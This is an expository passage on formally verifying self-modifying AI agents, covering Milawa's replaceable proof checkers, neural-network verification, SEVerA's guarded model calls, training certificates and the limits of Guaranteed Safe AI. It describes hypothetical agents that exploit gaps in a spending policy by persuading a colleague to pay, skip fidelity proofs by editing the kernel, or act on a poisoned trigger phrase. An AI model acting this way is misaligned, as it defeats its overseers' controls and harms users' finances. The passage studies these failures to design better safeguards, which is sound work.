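Agent 1 may act if it can prove that, as a result, it is assertible that it is assertible, and so on κ₁ times, that the goal is achieved. Agent 2 needs the same proof with κ₂ repetitions, which is one fewer. The proof that agent 1 may activate agent 2 adds one layer of assertibility, which exactly makes up the difference. All the agents reason in the same theory, so later agents are no weaker than earlier ones. But none of them proves that the goal will be achieved, and the number of layers between their conclusion and the goal has no definite value. A developer who wants to know whether the agent will overspend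 may reasonably find such a proof hard to interpret.

### Milawa's replaceable proof checker

The theorem prover Milawa has replaced its own proof checker ten times, with a machine-checked proof each time. Milawa, which Davis built and described in *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover* (2009), proves theorems about functions written in a simple form of the programming language Lisp.

Milawa starts with a checker called Level 1, which accepts only the most primitive steps of its logic. A command named "switch" replaces the current checker with another program. Before the kernel, the small program that runs these commands, carries out the switch, the current checker must have accepted a proof of the new program's fidelity claim. In simplified form, the claim is:

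for every x: if the new checker accepts x as a proof of S, then there is a p that Level 1 accepts as a proof of S

For example, the Level 2 checker can go from "A or B" to "B or A" in a single step. Level 1 has no such rule, but it has two others. One allows the line "not A, or A" at any time. The other, called Cut, derives "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A, or C". The longer proof is:

1. A or B, which is given.
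2. Not A, or A.
3. B or A, by Cut from lines 1 and 2, with A in place of C.

Davis wrote a function that takes any Level 1 proof of "A or B" and extends it in this way. He then proved that the result always has the right conclusion and that Level 1 always accepts it. Level 2 has 26 new rules, and each has such a function. Expanding every new rule in a Level 2 proof, step by step, produces a Level 1 proof of the same formula.

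The fidelity claim avoids the Löbian obstacle because it does not involve the truth of S. It has the form "if the new checker has a proof of S, then Prov(S)", whereas the failed argument needed "then S". Both halves of the claim are about strings of symbols, so a procedure for turning one string into another is enough to prove it. The exact copy that the old checker could not approve as sound satisfies the claim trivially, because every proof it accepts is already a Level 1 proof.

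After a switch, the kernel still has to go from Prov(S) to S. It adds S to its list of theorems as soon as the new checker accepts a proof, without a Level 1 proof of S. Moore emphasises in *Milawa* that nobody has to generate the Level 1 proof, because Davis has shown that it exists. The kernel's designer decided in advance that a proof of existence would be enough, which is the same remedy as letting Weaver's machine act on Prov(A).

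That decision requires trusting more than T's consistency. Suppose the new checker accepts x as a proof of S. T can confirm this by calculation and, using the fidelity claim, prove that a Level 1 proof of S exists. S is certain to be a theorem of T only if a proof really exists whenever T proves that one does. Peano arithmetic with the added false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent is itself consistent, but it fails this condition. It proves that 0 = 1 has a proof, and hence that every formula has one, so it could prove the fidelity of a checker that accepts everything. A consumer who already relies on T for safety claims has little reason to object to the extra trust.

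Milawa's method lets the checker change, but the induction over versions requires every replacement to accept only theorems of T, and the policy and the switching procedure to stay fixed. An agent that could edit the kernel could leave out the fidelity proof.

The fidelity claim is about a mathematical function, but the kernel then runs a compiled program with the same name, and the two could differ. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) explains that the kernel therefore defines every function in the logic and in Lisp together, and prevents users from redefining the kernel's own functions. Otherwise an agent could prove the fidelity of one checker and run another.

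### Eleven levels of speed

Davis aimed to verify a theorem prover that could carry out a whole strategy, such as rewriting a formula with known equations, as a single step. A Level 1 proof of this prover's fidelity was far too large to construct, so he added the new rules in stages and used each checker to approve the next.

Davis found the proofs with the Level 11 prover before anyone had reason to trust it. A program then translated the prover's proof of Level 2's fidelity into a Level 1 proof, its proof of Level 3's fidelity into a Level 2 proof, and so on. Milawa's user interface, which is part of the producer in the terms of proof-carrying code, lets people skip proofs and add arbitrary axioms. This causes no harm because the kernel checks the finished proofs.

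Each fidelity claim refers to Level 1, not to the level just below. If Level 2 accepts a proof of Level 3's fidelity, a Level 1 proof of the same claim must exist, and the same argument applies to every later level. Milawa's theory therefore stays the same at every level, whereas the theories in the chain from T₁₀₀₀ down to T₀ get weaker with every replacement.

Davis and Myreen compared the levels on a single theorem, which states that Milawa's procedure for calculating the values of expressions is faithful to the logic. The sizes are in millions of cells, Lisp's basic unit of storage:

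| Level | Steps the checker newly accepts | Size of the proof (million cells) | Time to check (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Primitive rules only | Failed after using more than 25 GB | – |
| 2 | Basic rules for "and", "or" and "not" | 8,289 | 31,451 |
| 3 | Rules for equality and basic functions | 4,310 | 5,323 |
| 4 | Groundwork for handling lists of alternatives | 1,117 | 2,816 |
| 5 | Use of assumptions during rewriting | 1,049 | 3,120 |
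| 6 | Core method for splitting a goal into cases | 426 | 2,737 |
| 7 | Full case splitting, with simplification | 222 | 1,874 |
| 8 | Detailed records of rewriting | 171 | 1,430 |
| 9 | Rewriting with unconditional equations | 129 | 440 |
| 10 | Rewriting with conditional equations | 58 | 457 |
| 11 | All remaining proof strategies | 27 | 163 |

From Level 2 to Level 11, the proof became about 300 times smaller and the checking time fell from almost nine hours to under three minutes. Not every level helped with this theorem. For instance, the proof took longer to check at Level 5 than at Level 4, and Davis and Myreen warn that the gains vary from proof to proof.

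The Level 1 proof that Level 2 is faithful contained 4,188 theorems, about 80% of which were general groundwork, and took up 1.7 gigabytes. The proofs for all the levels contained 13,563 theorems and took up 8.4 gigabytes.

None of this allows Milawa to prove a formula that has no proof in the original logic, because the fidelity claim rules that out. An agent with Milawa's method could make its checker faster and its proofs shorter any number of times, but a modification whose safety T cannot prove would remain unacceptable at every level. The difference between having no proof and having a very long one matters less on a real computer, which can't use a proof that doesn't fit into memory. The theorem in the table had a Level 1 proof in principle, but Davis's computers couldn't construct it.

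### Verification down to machine code

Milawa's levels reduce the question of whether to trust Level 11 to the same question about the kernel, which has 1,700 lines of Lisp. Davis and Myreen then used HOL4 to prove three things about what remained:

- Milawa's logic proves only true statements.
- The kernel's source code follows the logic.
- The program that runs the kernel executes its code correctly.

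Proving correct execution required a new Lisp system, Jitawa, because existing ones have many megabytes of source code and depend on the operating system. Jitawa had to compile new functions while running, since an installed checker would otherwise be too slow to use. It consists of 8,200 verified machine instructions, started by a small, unverified program in C and assembly language. The combined theorem covers every use of the switch command, so the kernel will never accept a proof of a false statement, however many checkers a user installs.

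A full run through Milawa's levels on Jitawa takes five days, about eight times as long as on a conventional Lisp system. A user has to trust the unverified startup program, HOL4, the formal description of the processor, and the processor itself.

HOL4 can prove that Milawa's logic is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, because higher-order logic is stronger. This justifies the trust that the switch command requires, since whenever a sound logic proves that a proof exists, that proof does exist. But HOL4 cannot prove its own logic sound. The verification gives people much better reasons to trust Milawa, and it relies on a theory that Milawa does not contain.

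### Probabilistic trust

Löb's theorem concerns proofs, but an agent might instead estimate how likely a new version is to do well. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, start from Stuart Armstrong's observation that the theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. They ask when an agent that maximises expected utility will trust a later version of itself, meaning that it would not prefer to modify that version if given the chance.

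Demski and colleagues consider agents that follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before seeing its present situation. In one version, the agent chooses its responses to all possible situations at once. They prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that its rewards depend only on its outward behaviour and not on how it reaches decisions. They find this result unsatisfying because an agent that has settled everything in advance never has to rely on a later decision it cannot predict.

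In the other version, the agent makes each choice separately, which can leave it with a worse outcome. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice, and its memory of the first press is erased before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will press red, although two greens would pay more. Such an agent would have a reason to change how it makes decisions.

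Demski and colleagues exclude these cases by assumption and prove that the agent then has no strict preference for modifying itself. The agent must know how it will decide later, but not what it will do. But the proof needs other strong assumptions. Each modification can change the agent's response to only one situation and cannot lead to further modifications. The agent must also estimate the value of its best action, without underestimating it, before it knows which action that is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

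They describe their results as mathematical sketches and call even the improved versions they hope for "woefully unrealistic". A more basic difficulty is that the results give a consumer no evidence to check before installing a modification. The theorems show when an agent has no motive to modify itself, and an agent with a harmful goal may meet their conditions as well as any other. An agent's confidence in a new checker could be a good reason to test it, but small risks add up over many replacements.

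### New axioms and a permanent checker

Löb's theorem limits only what T can prove, so the developers could still accept "if T proves S, then S" for every S and add it as an axiom. Anyone who installs modifications because T proves them safe already relies on this principle for claims about safety, so the extra risk is small. The developers can then use the enlarged theory to approve a checker that uses T, and enlarge it again when the agent needs another change to its checker.

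Other axioms, such as an agent's new assumptions about a processor or a library, need more care because they are easy to get wrong, as CryptoProver's invented axioms showed. Human reviewers would have to examine each one, but a well-chosen theory should rarely need new axioms. An agent that constantly asks for more is probably having trouble with its proofs for some reason other than missing axioms.

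The simplest policy is never to let the agent change the checker. Weaver similarly proposes limiting which parts of its source code a machine may rewrite. The agent could still change its tools, compiler and methods of finding proofs. The self-modifying Lean agents improved in this way while Lean stayed the same.

A fixed checker does forbid some modifications. By Gödel's theorem, T cannot prove some true claims, including some about programs. Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that Peano arithmetic cannot prove that number sequences called Goodstein sequences always reach zero. If an agent proposed a routine that ran until such a sequence reached zero, a checker limited to Peano arithmetic could never accept a proof that the routine stops for every starting number. The proof is not difficult in stronger theories.

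Useful programs seldom depend on such facts, and when they do, the agent can often rewrite them. For example, it could limit the routine to a million steps, which would make termination easy to prove. Nobody has measured how many valuable modifications would still be impossible to certify, but when proofs about payment routines, packet filters and cryptographic libraries failed, it was because they lacked a loop invariant or a correct specification, not because they needed a stronger theory.

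In practice, the problem with a fixed checker is more likely to be long proofs. If Davis had kept Level 1 forever, Milawa would have been nearly useless for large problems. A consumer can avoid most of these long proofs by fixing the kernel and the theory while allowing new checkers that come with fidelity proofs. Some would remain, because stronger axioms can shorten the proofs of theorems already provable in T, sometimes enormously, and a fidelity proof can't add those axioms.

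The agent also cannot repair an unsound checker by proving that a corrected version is faithful to the original. If the original accepts proofs of false claims, it may accept a fidelity proof for any replacement, including a worse checker. People therefore have to be able to replace the checker from outside, and they must then recheck every modification the faulty one accepted.

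## Modifications to learned weights

An agent can also change its behaviour by training its language model further, which replaces the file of learned weights but leaves the agent's checker and program code unchanged.

### Weights as data

The program that runs a neural network reads the weights from a file, then multiplies, adds and compares numbers in a fixed order. A proof that this program stays within its memory covers all weights of the right size. The proof therefore still applies after the agent replaces the weights, but it would apply equally if the new weights were random.

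To certify the new weights, the agent would have to prove something about the numbers themselves:

for all u in U: acceptable(u, f(W′, u))

Here U is the set of inputs that the network may receive. For a language model that reads email and web pages, U contains almost any text, and nobody has formally defined an acceptable reply to all of it. People have written such definitions for some narrow tasks. The ACAS Xu networks, for example, advise aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. They take five numbers and produce five scores, and their developers specified ten properties that the scores should have.

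### Proving bounds on a network's outputs

Several tools try to prove statements of this kind directly. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual contest between them. Each task consists of a network, a precondition on its inputs, a postcondition on its outputs and a time limit. A typical precondition lets every pixel of a photograph vary slightly, and the postcondition requires the network to give all the resulting images the same label.

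A tiny network shows how such a proof works. Its inputs a and b lie between 0 and 10, and it calculates:

h₁ = max(0, a − b)

h₂ = max(0, b − a)

y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose the postcondition is y ≤ 10. Many tools first compute bounds one layer at a time. These show that h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 10, which proves only that y ≤ 20. They then split the problem into cases. If a ≥ b, then h₂ = 0 and y = h₁ ≤ 10. If a < b, then h₁ = 0 and y = h₂ ≤ 10. The property therefore holds, but a network with k such units may need up to 2ᵏ cases, and each ACAS Xu network has 300.

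Suppose further training changes the first line to h₁ = max(0, 1.2a − b). With a = 10 and b = 0, the output is 12. The proof used the old weights at every step, so changing one of them is enough to invalidate it. Even an update that leaves the network's behaviour unchanged can make its properties harder to prove. One set of tasks in the 2026 contest came from Relusplitter, a program that rewrites networks in this way.

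The networks in the 2026 contest ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, almost all of them weights. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) list the same range for the previous year in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Tools attempted networks of these sizes but did not solve every task. The largest network was an image classifier, and the easiest of its tasks allowed only a single pixel to change. The contest also included two vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models. Their developers kept them to between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters because transformers are hard to verify. A language model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, is more than 100,000 times as large as either of them.

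Verification can be too slow even for networks trained to be easy to verify. α,β-CROWN, the winning tool in both years, failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 properties of six such image classifiers within the limit of 1,000 seconds per property.

These tools also don't fit the proof-carrying code model well. A tool that reports a violation has to supply an input that causes it, but the contest's rules don't require a checkable proof from a tool that reports that the property holds. Without one, the consumer would have to trust the whole tool, and an AI system, Claude Code, wrote the one that came second in 2026. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, whereas a real network rounds its results, so a property proved by a small margin may fail when the network runs.

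### A spending limit that holds for any weights

Often the consumer can avoid proving anything about the network. Suppose a network decides how much to pay, and the program around it pays the smaller of the network's proposal x and the remaining allowance, 100 − spent:

```
1  x := the network's proposal
2  r := 100 ⊖ spent
3  if x ≤ r, go to 5
4  x := r
5  pay x
6  spent := spent ⊕ x
7  return
```

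The verification-condition generator treats the proposal as an unknown number between 0 and 255. If p stands for the smaller of x and 100 ⊖ spent, the condition is:

for all spent, total and x: spent = total ∧ total ≤ 100 ⇒ total + p ≤ 100 ∧ spent ⊕ p = total + p

The proof is the same as for the repaired payment routine, with p in place of x, except for one step. The payment is now at most 100 − spent because the smaller of two numbers is never more than either of them, whereas the earlier proof got this bound from the program's test.

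The weights do not appear in the formula, so retraining leaves it unchanged. The old proof still applies, and the consumer has nothing new to check. If spent = 90 and the network proposes 8 units, the program pays 8. If a retrained network proposes 200, it pays 10. L3M relies on the same idea when it limits an agent's authority on the assumption that an attacker controls the model.

The proof assumes that the network can affect the account only through x. The program should also raise any negative x to zero. Suppose it used signed numbers without this check, and x was −50 when spent = 90. The program would choose −50, the smaller of −50 and 10. If the payment system ignored the negative payment but the program still added it to the counter, spent would fall to 40, and the agent could pay out another 60 units for a total of 150.

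A similar proof can show that a program doesn't leak a password, but that guarantee may not hold after retraining. If the program never gives the password to the network, self-composition can show that two runs with the same weights but different passwords produce equal outputs. But if the agent later trains the network on conversations that contain the password, the weights also depend on the password, so the assumption that both runs use the same weights is false.

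The agent can obey the spending limit and still spend badly. If the network selects a flight that costs 200 units, the program may pay 10 units towards it and get nothing in return. The earlier routine, which refused payments above the allowance, would have kept the money. A network that sent all 100 units to a fraudster would also obey the policy. Checking whether a retrained network makes better purchases requires a statistical acceptance test.

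### Contracts on calls to a model

*SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu et al., 2026) applies this approach to agents written by language models. A language model, called the planner, writes an agent program in Dafny. The program can call other models, but only through a wrapper called a formally guarded generative model. For each call, the planner writes a contract (a precondition and a postcondition), a small program that builds the prompt, and a fallback that produces a permitted output without using a model.

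A guarded call works as follows:

1. The prompting program turns the inputs into a prompt.
2. The model generates an output.
3. A checker evaluates the postcondition on that output. If the postcondition holds, the call returns the output.
4. Otherwise, the checker lists the conditions that failed, and the prompting program can use this list in the next prompt.
5. After a fixed number of failures, five in the experiments, the call returns the fallback's output.

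The checker can always complete step 3 because the postcondition must not contain "for all" or "there exists", and every function in it must be computable. The fallback is ordinary code, so Dafny's verifier can prove that it satisfies the contract.

One of the planner's contracts is close to the spending limit. It requires a number y between a lower limit l and an upper limit u, with the precondition l ≤ u. The fallback takes the last rejected output and returns:

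min(max(l, y), u)

With l = 0 and u = 100 − spent, this fallback reduces payments that are too large and raises negative ones to zero. The precondition becomes spent ≤ 100, which the routine's invariant guarantees. If spent could reach 120, the upper limit would be −20, and no output could satisfy the contract.

Banerjee and colleagues prove that a guarded call satisfies its contract for every input that meets the precondition and for every setting of the model's weights. The proof works because each output either passed the checker or came from the fallback, which Dafny has verified. Dafny then uses the contracts to prove that the whole agent program meets the user's specification, without examining the models inside it.

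In one example, the agent has to recover a formula from noisy data. The true formula is y = √(1.23x) for x ≥ 0, but the user knows only that y is at least x^0.8 when x ≤ 1 and at least √x when x ≥ 1. The planner first proposed y = ax + b, with small neural networks choosing a and b between 0 and 1. Dafny rejected this because some weights might give a = b = 0, which would make y too small.

The planner's next formula was y = a·x^d, with a between 1 and 1.5 and d between 0.5 and 0.8. When x ≤ 1, an exponent of at most 0.8 gives at least x^0.8. When x ≥ 1, an exponent of at least 0.5 gives at least √x. Multiplying by a, which is at least 1, cannot make the result smaller. Every permitted choice of a and d therefore meets the specification, so training could search for the best fit without risk of violating it. Training produced a = 1.11 and d = 0.503, close to the true values of about 1.109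 and 0.5.

The guarantee depends on axioms and contracts for library functions, which users supply and SEVerA does not verify. One axiom in the paper states that, for every real number x ≤ 1, a larger exponent never gives a larger power. This is false for x = −1, since (−1)² = 1 is larger than (−1)¹ = −1. The accepted formula is unaffected because the program calculates powers only for positive x, but a proof about another program might rely on the axiom and reach a false conclusion. The consumer must also trust Dafny's verifier and the tool that translates the finished agent into Python.

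### Violations and performance in SEVerA's tests

Banerjee and colleagues tested SEVerA on four kinds of task, including program verification, customer service and mathematics. In the verification tests, the agent adds loop invariants and other annotations so that Dafny can verify a program, and its contract forbids changing the program itself. In the customer-service tests, every tool call must comply with a company's policy, such as its rules on who can get a refund. In the mathematics test, the agent turns word problems into symbolic expressions that must follow a formal grammar.

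The table shows the percentage of tasks each system solved, with its violation rate in brackets. The existing systems are a hand-built agent for Dafny; Agent-C, a customer-service agent that checks each tool call; and CRANE, which restricts the symbols a model can output.

| Test | Model alone | Existing system | SEVerA without constraints | SEVerA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny: HumanEvalDafny | 73.7 (8.1) | 86.9 (4.0) | 84.8 (5.1) | 97.0 (0) |
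| Dafny: DafnyBench | 68.7 (10.3) | 81.6 (8.2) | 79.2 (7.9) | 89.1 (0) |
| Customer service: retail | 11.3 (76.3) | 42.2 (0) | 49.4 (10.3) | 53.6 (0) |
| Customer service: airline | 13.2 (68.4) | 39.4 (0) | 44.7 (25.5) | 52.6 (0) |
| Mathematics: GSM-Symbolic | 38.3 (10.6) | 44.7 (2.1) | – | 66.0 (0) |

The zeros in the last column are what the theorem predicts if its assumptions hold. The improvement in performance is more surprising, since one might expect constraints to reduce it. Banerjee and colleagues attribute it mainly to the constraints steering the planner away from programs that take shortcuts. The list of failed conditions also helps, since SEVerA's score on HumanEvalDafny fell from 97.0% to 88.8% without it.

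Some of the comparisons involve few tasks. Banerjee and colleagues emphasise that SEVerA with the small model Qwen3-8B beat Agent-C with the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the airline test, by 52.6% to 47.3%. After they set aside tasks for training and examples, 38 remained, so the difference is two tasks.

Only the mathematics test involved retraining a language model. Banerjee and colleagues could not access the weights of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they used for Dafny, and training on long customer-service conversations would have cost too much. On the mathematics test, training Qwen3-8B raised accuracy from 53.2% to 66.0% (six more of the 47 questions), and there were still no violations. This test is small, but the guarantee doesn't depend on it because the theorem covers all weights.

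A third of the answers were still wrong, although every expression followed the grammar. On the airline test, the agent never broke the policy but failed to resolve almost half of the requests. The fallback produced 21.6% of the final outputs on that test, and by itself would have solved only 5.4% of the tasks. If an agent's model got steadily worse, the agent would use the fallback more and more often and become almost useless, even though its guarantee would still hold.

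The fourth task was finding formulas, as in the example with √(1.23x). PySR, a standard tool for this, violated the specification on 63% of the problems, and an earlier system based on language models did so on 31% to 34%. SEVerA found a verified formula for 33 of the 35 problems and returned nothing for the other two.

### Certificates of origin

Cryptographers have developed certificates that do concern particular weights. They use zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. The party that trains the model first publishes a commitment to the data and the weights, a kind of sealed record that it cannot change later. It can then prove either of two statements about them. Here D is the training data and s is the random seed:

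- Training: W′ = Train(W, D, s)
- Inference: y = f(W′, u)

A training certificate shows that the new weights came from the stated procedure and data, while an inference certificate shows that a particular output came from the stated weights.

Training is much harder to prove, because it takes many steps that each depend on the previous one. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), researchers long considered proofs of training impractical for large neural networks, and most early work covered simple models such as decision trees. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proposes proofs of training for large language models. Inference proofs for these models already existed, and *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) lists zkLLM and zkGPT as examples.

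Neither certificate shows that the network behaves well. Suppose an attacker adds 1,000 false records to an agent's training data, each giving full payment as the correct response to an invoice that contains a certain phrase. The agent follows the approved training procedure exactly and produces a valid training certificate. The new network then pays fraudulent invoices that contain the phrase, and an inference certificate for each payment confirms that the approved weights proposed it.

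An auditor could examine the data without seeing all of it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which auditors can request the result of any function of the committed data and weights, with a proof that the result is correct. An auditor could ask how many invoices contain the phrase, but would first have to know the phrase.

To infer a network's behaviour from its origin, the consumer would also need a theorem that every network produced by this procedure from approved data meets the specification. Such theorems are hard to obtain even when the procedure aims at one simple property. The image classifiers that α,β-CROWN examined were trained with methods designed to keep labels stable under small changes to the image. Ladner and colleagues report that one of them labelled 83.5% of test images correctly, but the tool could prove the correct label stable for only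 66.0%. The training method did not guarantee that any particular label was stable, so the tool had to check each image separately.

Certificates of origin can connect other evidence to the right weights. If a consumer has tested a model that runs on someone else's computer, an inference certificate can show that an answer came from the tested weights and not from a cheaper or altered model. A training certificate can show that the agent trained only on data that people had approved. The wrapped payment program stays within its limit without either certificate, because its proof holds wherever the weights came from.

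## What no proof about code can establish

The proof for the wrapped payment program shows that no more than 100 units leave the account, whatever weights the agent's model has. The developers probably also want to know that the agent won't hurt anyone and that it will still have good goals after a thousand modifications. A proof about code can't by itself establish either claim.

### Three obstacles

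Some properties are provable only under assumptions about the world. For example, a policy might require that a DNA synthesiser, a machine that builds DNA molecules to order, never make anything that could infect a person. A producer can prove a good deal about the machine's software, but whether the machine meets the policy also depends on which molecules can infect people, a fact of biology that the producer has to assume in the proof.

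Other properties cannot be stated in the policy's vocabulary. The spending policy has symbols for the counter, the payment and the money that has left the account. It has no symbol for anyone else's money, so it can't prohibit the agent from getting other people to pay. The consumer can add new terms, such as a record of every message the agent sends, but a term for something outside the computer requires new assumptions about the world.

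There are also properties that nobody knows how to state. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about borderline cases. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but this would take a reliable way to find out what a model believes.

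Research could remove some of these obstacles more fully than others. Experiments can support an assumption about biology, but no advance in logic will turn it into a theorem about code. Adding a missing term mostly takes work. It is an open question whether anyone will ever define harm well enough for a proof.

### The argument that only proof is enough

Tegmark and Omohundro base their proposal on the fact that even a superintelligent system can't do what is provably impossible. They want proof-carrying code to run on hardware that won't run any program without a valid proof. People would control the specifications, with help from AI. AI would write the code and the proofs but never the proof checker. They expect most of these programs not to be neural networks, because a language model's inner workings are too messy to verify. AI would instead extract what a network has learned and rewrite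 it as ordinary code.

Their main example is a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, has a laboratory make it and spreads it with drones. In their scheme, the design software, the chips it runs on, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each operate only if given a proof of safety.

They also argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful hostile AI may well find it. Their argument relies on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which a statement has a proof from a set of axioms if it is true in every situation that fits those axioms.

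This is correct for a closed computer with finitely many states and a complete description. In principle, one could check every state the computer can reach, and if none broke the rule, the list of states would be a proof. But the argument doesn't carry over to a computer that interacts with the world. Suppose the axioms describe the repaired payment routine but don't state that no other program writes to its counter. Then it can't be proved that the agent stays within the spending limit, because the axioms also fit a computer where another program does write to the counter. The actual computer may have no such program, and the agent may never exceed the limit, so the missing proof shows only that the axioms allow a violation.

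Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, divide a guarantee into a world model, which describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification, which describes the acceptable effects, and a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification if the model is right. They point out that without a world model, one can verify only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, not what those outputs lead to. The verifier may bound the probability of failure instead of proving that failure is impossible.

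### Obeying the policy and defeating its purpose

Suppose the agent has spent 90 of its 100 units, and the hotel its user wants costs 200. It writes to one of the user's colleagues and persuades her to put the room on her own card. Only 90 units have left the account, so the agent has obeyed its policy and the proof still holds, even though the agent has run up the kind of large bill the developers introduced the limit to prevent.

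The general argument is:

1. A valid proof shows only that a modification obeys the formal policy.
2. The policy permits some things that its authors wanted to prevent.
3. An agent that tries many modifications to get better results will tend to find these gaps.
4. Therefore, an agent can pass every check and still defeat the policy's purpose.

The first premise holds for every formal proof, but whether the second holds depends on the policy. The rule that a user's code may not write to another user's table entry is almost exactly what the kernel's owners want. Tegmark and Omohundro recommend starting with such rules before trying to formalise "don't drive humanity extinct". For example, they consider it quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials.

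Even this rule leaves a gap, because an attacker may talk an employee into revealing a password. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI systems to manipulate people through persuasion, bribery and blackmail. They also report that the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was 00000000 for 15 years. A lock that opened only for the correct code would have met its specification, even though the code was easy to guess.

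The third premise is a version of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that an easily measured substitute for harm may match people's judgement in normal situations but fail when a capable system optimises for it. They require specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by going further. The spending limit meets this requirement, since an agent that has spent 50 units complies as fully as one that has spent nothing. But the agent still has a reason to complete purchases, and when the limit blocks the direct way, other ways become more attractive.

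The developers could forbid messages that ask for money, but they would then have to define what counts as asking. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications on a scale from 0 to 7. The spending limit is at level 3, which covers handwritten rules about limited properties. At level 4, a specification can use a neural network to recognise a human concept, such as a request for money. A proof could then show that the agent sends only messages the network classifies as harmless. If the network didn't recognise "it would be such a shame to cancel the trip" as a request, the agent could send it with a valid proof. Level 7, a specification of everything people might want in every context, is far beyond anything that exists.

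A stricter rule that lets the agent write only to its user avoids the definition. The agent then can't persuade the colleague, but it also can't ask the hotel about a late arrival. Nora Ammann, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, defends this approach in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She suggests specifying which states a system may enter in a particular context, which is easier than formalising human preferences as a whole. However, such a rule also blocks many harmless options, and it still covers only the dangers that the people who wrote it thought of.

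AI could help find gaps in a policy. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having it generate cases on which two candidate specifications disagree. For the policies "spent ≤ 100" and "total ≤ 100", one such case is when the faulty routine pays 200 units after 90 have already been spent. A person who saw this case would know at once which policy to choose. The choice is harder with the colleague's credit card, because some users would be happy with the arrangement.

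Making proofs easier to produce does not help with this problem. Willison (2025), in *Prediction*, reports Martin Kleppmann's forecast that AI will bring formal verification into mainstream programming, both because machine-written code needs it and because language models make the tools easier to use. If he is right, mistakes in code will become rarer, and a larger share of the remaining failures will come from policies that specify the wrong thing.

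### Models of the world

A proof about an agent's effects on the world needs a world model among its premises, and no proof checker can confirm that the model is accurate.

Andrew Dickson, whose critique Ammann quotes at length, illustrates this with the Perseverance spacecraft, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but not that the spacecraft would land safely, or even that a defective transistor wouldn't make the software fail. Dickson expects that proofs about AI systems in the physical world will likewise apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of that world.

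Ammann agrees that the guarantees concern a model and that no model is perfect, but she replies that an inexact model can still be true. For example, a prediction that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be correct without giving the exact temperature. A model made up of such cautious statements is called a sound overapproximation, because it allows for everything that can really happen and for some things that can't.

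For example, suppose the bank charges a fee for each payment, and the agent can't predict it. If the developers assume only that the fee is between 0 and 3 units, the program can make a payment of x whenever:

total + x + 3 ≤ 100

With total = 90, the program may pay up to 7 units. Whether the bank's fee is 1, 2 or 3 units, the account loses at most 100 overall. Nobody had to model how the bank calculates its fees, but the upper limit of 3 on the fee is still a claim about the bank. If the program pays 7 units and the bank charges 5, the account loses 102.

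Another reply is to include the model's unreliability in the guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a system that provably meets its specification for n steps according to the model. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, the system meets the specification in the real world with a probability of at least:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Over 1,000 steps, this is 99.9% if ε = 0.000001 but only about 37% if ε = 0.001. The proof is the same in both cases, so the strength of the guarantee depends on ε, which must come from observation. The formula gives a minimum, and the real system may do better because not every model error leads to a violation.

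Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI systems become able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because an agent could predict people well using knowledge in its weights that nobody can read, whereas a proof needs a model that people can inspect. They acknowledge that a model of human behaviour may have to sacrifice either accuracy or clarity. An agent can also do harm by accident, without predicting anything accurately.

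Their most general reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a formal model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This is a good reason to write assumptions down, but in making this reply they also concede that no proof removes the need for assumptions.

Ammann limits her claims accordingly. She considers the approach suitable for electrical grids and supply chains, where the science is well understood, but not for chatbots or for problems that depend on what individual people do. She also excludes AI systems that can discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. Such a system might find an effect that its world model left out.

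One reader asked how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Another suggested treating people as safe from messages below a certain number of bits, but admitted that nobody knows what the number should be.

### Hardware and DNA

The assumptions about the processor are more limited, but they can fail too. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical properties of the hardware. Attackers can also exploit channels that the model leaves out, such as the response times in the email example.

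Tegmark and Omohundro would extend proofs to the hardware. They want devices to have sensors for temperature, electric fields, radiation and acceleration, and to erase their secret keys when they detect tampering. Ideally, someone would prove that such a device detects every physically possible attack. They acknowledge that an attacker with enough energy can probably destroy any device, and that a device that erases its keys when disturbed is easy to disable. A proof of detection would also depend on a model of the physics involved.

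Dickson also asks how anyone can know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Ammann answers that cryptography can tie a proof to a particular device, but concedes that this still requires trusting that nobody has tampered with the hardware.

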